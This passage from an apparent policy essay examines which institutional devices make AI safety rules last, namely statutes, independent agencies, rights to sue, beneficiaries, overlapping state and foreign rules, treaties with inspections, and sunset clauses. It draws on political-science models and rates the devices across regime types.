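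- **United States.** The study treats the federal AI inventories as an executive measure that lasted. But Congress also wrote them into a statute in December 2022, for five years, so their survival may owe something to a law. The notice requirement, which had no such backing, disappeared.
- **European Union.** The AI Act is still in force, but lawmakers postponed its duties on high-risk systems before those duties began.
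- **Canada.** The AI bill lapsed before it became law, so it gives no evidence about how long statutes last. The executive could amend the directive that remains, but the study reports no case of a government weakening it.
- **Colorado.** Legislators replaced the state's AI statute two years after passing it, before its main duties had taken effect.

The study's distinction between a duty on an agency and a right a person can use is more helpful. North Carolina's rules tell agencies to notify people who may be affected by AI, but state that they create no enforceable right. If a later governor's agencies stop sending notices, nobody can sue. A right to sue would let ordinary people resist this kind of hollowing out even when the executive has lost interest. A North Carolina bill that would give deepfake victims a right to sue has not moved since 2025. Colorado's new law gives people notice,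 correction and human review, but leaves enforcement to the attorney general. California's SB 53 also leaves the attorney general to seek penalties for breaches of its safety duties.

### Independent agencies

Moe's explanation of why politicians create independent agencies starts from their fear of losing office. According to de Figueiredo's (2001) summary in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, a group in power knows that its opponents may soon control whatever it builds. It therefore writes detailed rules that limit the agency's discretion, hires professionals who guard their autonomy, restricts political oversight and gives courts a larger role. It relies on the difficulty of passing new laws to keep these protections in place.

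The protections also make the agency worse at its job, because they constrain the people who created it. Opponents' votes are often needed too, and according to adambrown.info's reading notes on Moe's 1989 essay *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, opponents ask for appeals, delays and requirements for "objective" justification that slow the agency down. An AI regulator created through such a compromise could be too rigid to keep up with the technology and too slow to stop a dangerous release.

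De Figueiredo asked when politicians would use this protection. In his model, two groups compete for power repeatedly, and whichever wins can overturn the other's programmes or leave them alone. If their chances are close, each expects to be out of office often, so both gain from mutual restraint. If one group nearly always wins, only the weaker one insulates its programmes, on the rare occasions when it holds power. An entrenched ruler is an extreme case of the stronger group and has little reason to build protections against a successor.

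In Lewis's model, rules that limit how many of an agency's members can come from one party are associated with a typical lifetime about 3.2 times as long. The model estimates the logarithm of an agency's lifetime, so the coefficient of 1.16 for these rules multiplies the typical lifetime by e^1.16.

| Feature | Share of agencies | Typical lifetime compared with agencies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
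| Budget outside normal White House review | 9% | 4.1 times |
| Limit on members from one party | 5% | 3.2 times |
| Created by statute | 42% | 1.6 times |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Its own line in the budget | 62% | 1.1 times |

The estimate for fixed terms is weak, and the one for a budget line is indistinguishable from no effect. Agencies run by a commission lasted half as long as others, perhaps because critics saw them as slow. But adding fixed terms and party limits gave a commission about 2.5 times the typical lifetime of an agency with none of these features.

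An agency can survive while its policy changes completely. Lewis cites research finding that presidents needed, on average, only about two years of appointments to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board, even though its members had fixed terms.

The Supreme Court has since removed much of the legal basis for this device. On 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, it voted six to three to strike down the rule that a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, overruling a 1935 precedent (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). The law firm DLA Piper, in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), interprets the ruling as letting presidents remove the heads of most independent regulators at will. The same day, the court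 voted five to four to keep a Federal Reserve governor in her post while her case continued. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on a national tradition of protecting central banking from politics, and an AI regulator could not claim a similar tradition.

Lewis's figures come from decades when politicians assumed that these protections were valid, so they overstate how long a new American agency would last. The ruling also changes who would benefit from creating such an agency. If Congress gave a commission the power to block unsafe models, the president could dismiss its members and direct how their replacements used that power.

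### Beneficiaries, sunk costs and budgets

Some reforms last because people reorganise their lives or businesses around them. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* follows reforms in six areas of American policy and argues that the ones that last break up the old network of agencies, committees and lobbies. In 1978 Congress ended federal control of air fares and routes, and in 1985 it closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had set them. By then airlines had redrawn their networks, and no regulator remained to restore the old system. In 1996 Congress cut the link between farm subsidies and crop prices, but it left the farm lobbies and agriculture committees as they were. When prices fell, Congress voted emergency payments, and in 2002 it restored price-linked support.

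In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Patashnik added that durable policies divide their opponents and lead companies or consumers to make investments that are hard to reverse. Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms* that the book is about reforms made for the general public without strong interest groups behind them. AI safety rules usually fit this description, because everyone gains a little from a lower risk of disaster but hardly anyone will lobby for it. Lawmakers may therefore have to create groups that will.

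Auditors are the most obvious candidates to oppose repeal. Developers that have already paid for safety teams might also oppose it, because it would let rivals skip the expense. This support takes time to develop. Colorado's law and the EU's high-risk rules were both changed after passage but before they applied, when companies could already estimate the cost but nobody had yet been protected. Smaller duties that started at once might have gained defenders sooner, though the EU would still have lacked the technical standards it needed. Freitas-Groff's finding that close ballot measures did not gain support over time is another reason to be cautious about expecting support to grow.

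Money and staff offer weaker protection. Lewis found no clear difference in survival between agencies with and without their own budget line, but agencies outside normal White House budget review lasted much longer. Some of those agencies also funded themselves through fees or sales. A testing institute could charge developers for each evaluation, which would protect it from budget cuts but make it depend on the companies it tests. Multi-year funding also helps, as with the C$50 million over five years for Canada's institute, although a later government can decide not to spend it. Specialist staff are the easiest part of an institute to lose and the hardest to replace, and after a two-year hiring freeze, a successor government may have nobody left to train new evaluators.

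### Overlapping rules in states and other countries

If several governments adopt similar rules, opponents have to defeat each one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York allows 72 hours for a report, and California usually allows 15 days. A developer that won repeal in one state would still have to meet most of the same requirements in the other.

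Suppose three states have similar laws and each law has a 3 percent chance of repeal every year. After ten years, each has a 26 percent chance of having been repealed. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three are gone is 0.26³, or about 2 percent. But Congress could override all three at once. If the chance of that is also 3 percent a year, the chance of losing all three within ten years rises to about 28 percent. Adding more states gives almost no protection against federal preemption, so whether Congress preempts the laws matters more to their durability than how many states join.

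Technological change can also weaken overlapping laws at the same time. California and New York both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, so neither law covers a capable model trained with fewer. Copying another state's wording simplifies compliance, but it also reproduces gaps like this one.

The number of states that might join is also smaller than the count of state AI laws suggests. That count, cited by Gaikwad and colleagues, rose from one in 2016 to 131 in 2024, but most of the laws concern narrower subjects than catastrophic risk. A North Carolina bill that would make developers report safety incidents within 72 hours has been in committee since March 2025.

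Foreign rules can keep safety requirements in place because domestic politicians cannot repeal them. The EU's duties on general-purpose models apply to American companies that sell there, whatever the US government decides. A company may still withdraw a product from Europe, or its government may press the EU to relax the rules. Overlapping jurisdictions also offer some protection under autocracy. A national leadership can overrule its own provinces, but it cannot repeal the European requirements that a Chinese developer with European customers has to meet.

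### Treaties and inspectors

A ratified treaty can show that a commitment has support at home, and it can also penalize a country for abandoning it. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* includes agreements with heavy exit penalties among the ways governments constrain their successors, and describes these agreements as common in trade. A country that leaves a trade agreement may lose access to markets. No AI agreement so far offers members anything as valuable. Under an agreement that gave members advanced chips in return for inspections, a later government that withdrew would face a noticeable loss.

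Outside inspectors help partners see whether a government is complying. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Obama had not submitted the deal to the Senate, so his successor could withdraw on his own authority. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in December 2002 and announced weeks later that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspections gave the world an early warning, but they did not stop the ruler from leaving.

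Even so, this device can work without elections or independent courts, because the pressure comes from abroad. A personalist ruler who values the benefits may keep an agreement that no domestic body could enforce. AI commitments would be harder to inspect than nuclear ones, because a data centre running a forbidden training job can look much like one running a permitted job.

### Rules that have to change

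In 1991 Argentina fixed its peso by law at one to the dollar to end extreme inflation. People and companies borrowed in dollars because they trusted the law, which made abandoning it ruinous. The opposition won the presidency in 1999 and kept the rule. But the rule prevented the government from adjusting the currency during a long recession, and it collapsed in January 2002 amid a debt default and frozen bank accounts. The commitment lasted almost eleven years, and its durability made the eventual failure worse.

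*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* includes a model of when politicians should fix a policy in place. Three parties want different policies, and a randomly chosen pair governs in each of two periods. Before the second period, circumstances change and every party's ideal policy shifts by the same unpredictable amount. The first government can either fix its policy for both periods or leave its successor free to choose.

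Suppose three parties' ideal policies form a triangle with sides of 6 units, and a party's loss is the square of the distance between its ideal and the actual policy. Two governing parties meet halfway, 3 units from each ideal, and each loses 9. If they leave the policy open, each has a two in three chance of governing again and losing 9, and a one in three chance of being excluded and losing 27, for an average loss of 15. If they fix the policy, each loses 9 plus *V*, the average squared size of the shift in circumstances, so they should fix it only if *V* is below 6.

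With ideals 12 units apart, that limit rises to 24. Greater disagreement makes fixing a policy more attractive, while faster change makes it less so. If all three parties govern in both periods, none fears exclusion, so they never fix the policy.

AI policy combines sharp disagreement with very fast change, so under the model, neither course suits a whole law. But some parts of a law become outdated faster than others. A duty to report accidents or the existence of a testing office should still make sense in ten years, while a computing threshold may not last two. Lawmakers can put the longer-lasting parts in a statute and make the numbers easier to change, which they commonly do in one of three ways.

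A **review date** requires someone to examine the rule and report on it. The old rule continues if nobody acts, so a review cannot by itself update an outdated number. But it brings a neglected rule back to politicians' attention, which helps both those who want to strengthen it and those who want to repeal it.

A **sunset clause** ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. In the earlier example, players who wanted 2, 3 and 8 deadlocked, so the testing law stayed at 7. With a sunset clause, the law would drop to 0 if they deadlocked. The player at 2 would then accept nothing above 4, and the player at 8 would have to settle for 4 at most. A clause can also make a stricter rule apply automatically if legislators fail to agree. If that rule is 10, the player at 8 would accept nothing below 6, and the law would end up between 6 and 8. Supporters of strict rules should prefer this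 kind of clause, but they would need their opponents' votes to pass it.

Sunset clauses often fail to end policies that have gained beneficiaries. Congress set the tax cuts of 2001 to expire at the end of 2010, extended them for two years and then made most of them permanent.

With **standards that an agency updates**, the statute sets the duty and the agency sets the details. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can change the computing threshold above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, though the Parliament or the Council can block the change. California has no such procedure, so changing its threshold takes a legislative vote. A hostile agency could use the same power to raise a threshold until it covered no models. Lawmakers can limit this by setting a permitted range, or by letting the agency tighten a rule quickly but loosen it only with the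 legislature's consent. The second option also makes it harder to loosen standards that were too strict to begin with.

### Countries that manage both

Veto-player theory suggests that a country able to keep its promises will be slow to adapt. In *Veto Players, Intertemporal Interactions and Policy Adaptability*, a paper for the Inter-American Development Bank, Scartascini, Stein and Tommasi (2008) argue that politicians who bargain repeatedly can escape this trade-off. A party may accept a change that hurts it now if it trusts the others to compensate it later.

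In the model, a government has a budget each year, and one party needs it most. Spending the budget on that need helps that party most and gives the others a smaller benefit. The party that makes the proposal can instead try to take the budget for itself, but it needs the consent of every other veto player. If they let it cheat, cooperation ends for good.

Suppose there are five parties, the budget is worth 1, good use of it gives each party an extra 0.2, and each values next year's benefits at 70 percent of this year's. Lasting cooperation is worth about 0.37 to each party, so a party will want at least that much to go along with cheating. With two veto players, a party that cheats has to pay one partner and keeps 0.63. Cooperating is worth only 0.57 to it (0.2 now plus 0.37 later), so it cheats. With three veto players, it would have to pay two partners and keep only 0.25, so it cooperates.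 In this example, an additional veto player makes policy both steadier and more responsive to need.

Scartascini and colleagues tested the idea on 117 countries. They combined international ratings, mostly from surveys, into one score for policy stability and another for adaptability. They also scored how far each country's institutions favoured cooperation, using the strength of its parties, the independence of its judges and the stability of its cabinets. After adjusting for income, region and type of legal system, they found that the correlation between stability and adaptability was +0.40 in the 95 more cooperative countries and −0.60 in the 22 least cooperative. The negative correlation is the trade-off that veto-player theory predicts.

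The negative result depends on where the researchers divided the sample. When they split the countries into two roughly equal halves, the correlation in the less cooperative half was −0.02, which is practically zero. Survey answers may also exaggerate the positive link, because people who think a country is well governed tend to rate it highly on everything. Countries with more veto players tended to be more adaptable, but this link was no longer significant once the researchers included the cooperation score. The evidence therefore undermines the claim that stable countries must be rigid, but it does not show that adding veto players makes them flexible.

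Argentine governments, for example, repeatedly changed the pension system by quick decisions without fixing its main problems, while Chile made fewer changes, after more analysis and consultation, and adapted better. But cooperation among those in power can leave others out. Scartascini and colleagues mention power-sharing agreements in Colombia and Venezuela that produced fairly effective policy, mainly for an elite. Parties and AI companies could likewise keep their bargains with one another for years while ignoring people who had no part in them.

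### Which devices work where

Without elections or independent courts, a device has to work through the ruler's own interests or through other governments. Companies' sunk costs can give a ruler who needs those companies a reason to keep a commitment. In a party-based regime, a ministry may also defend rules that give it staff and influence. Chinese ministries, for example, have competed over AI. The ratings below are judgements based on evidence from other kinds of policy, because researchers have not compared these devices on AI rules.

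| Device | Democracy with several veto players | Democracy with a one-party majority | Party-based regime | Personalist regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with support from several parties | Strong against repeal, weak against neglect | Fair while the main parties still agree | Weak; leaders can change or ignore it | Almost none |
| Independent agency | Fair; weaker in the United States since June 2026 | Weak; a new majority can abolish it | Not independent, but may defend its powers | Almost none |
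| Right to sue | Strong until repealed | Strong until repealed | Weak | None |
| Organised beneficiaries and sunk costs | Strong once in place | Strong once in place | Fair for groups the party needs | Fair for groups the ruler needs |
| Protected money and staff | Fair | Weak | Fair if a ministry gains | Depends on the ruler |
| Overlapping rules | Strong unless national law overrides them | Depends on regional powers and foreign rules | Foreign rules only | Foreign rules only |
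| Treaty with inspections | Fair if leaving is costly | Fair if leaving is costly | Fair if leaving is costly | Fair only while the ruler wants the benefits |
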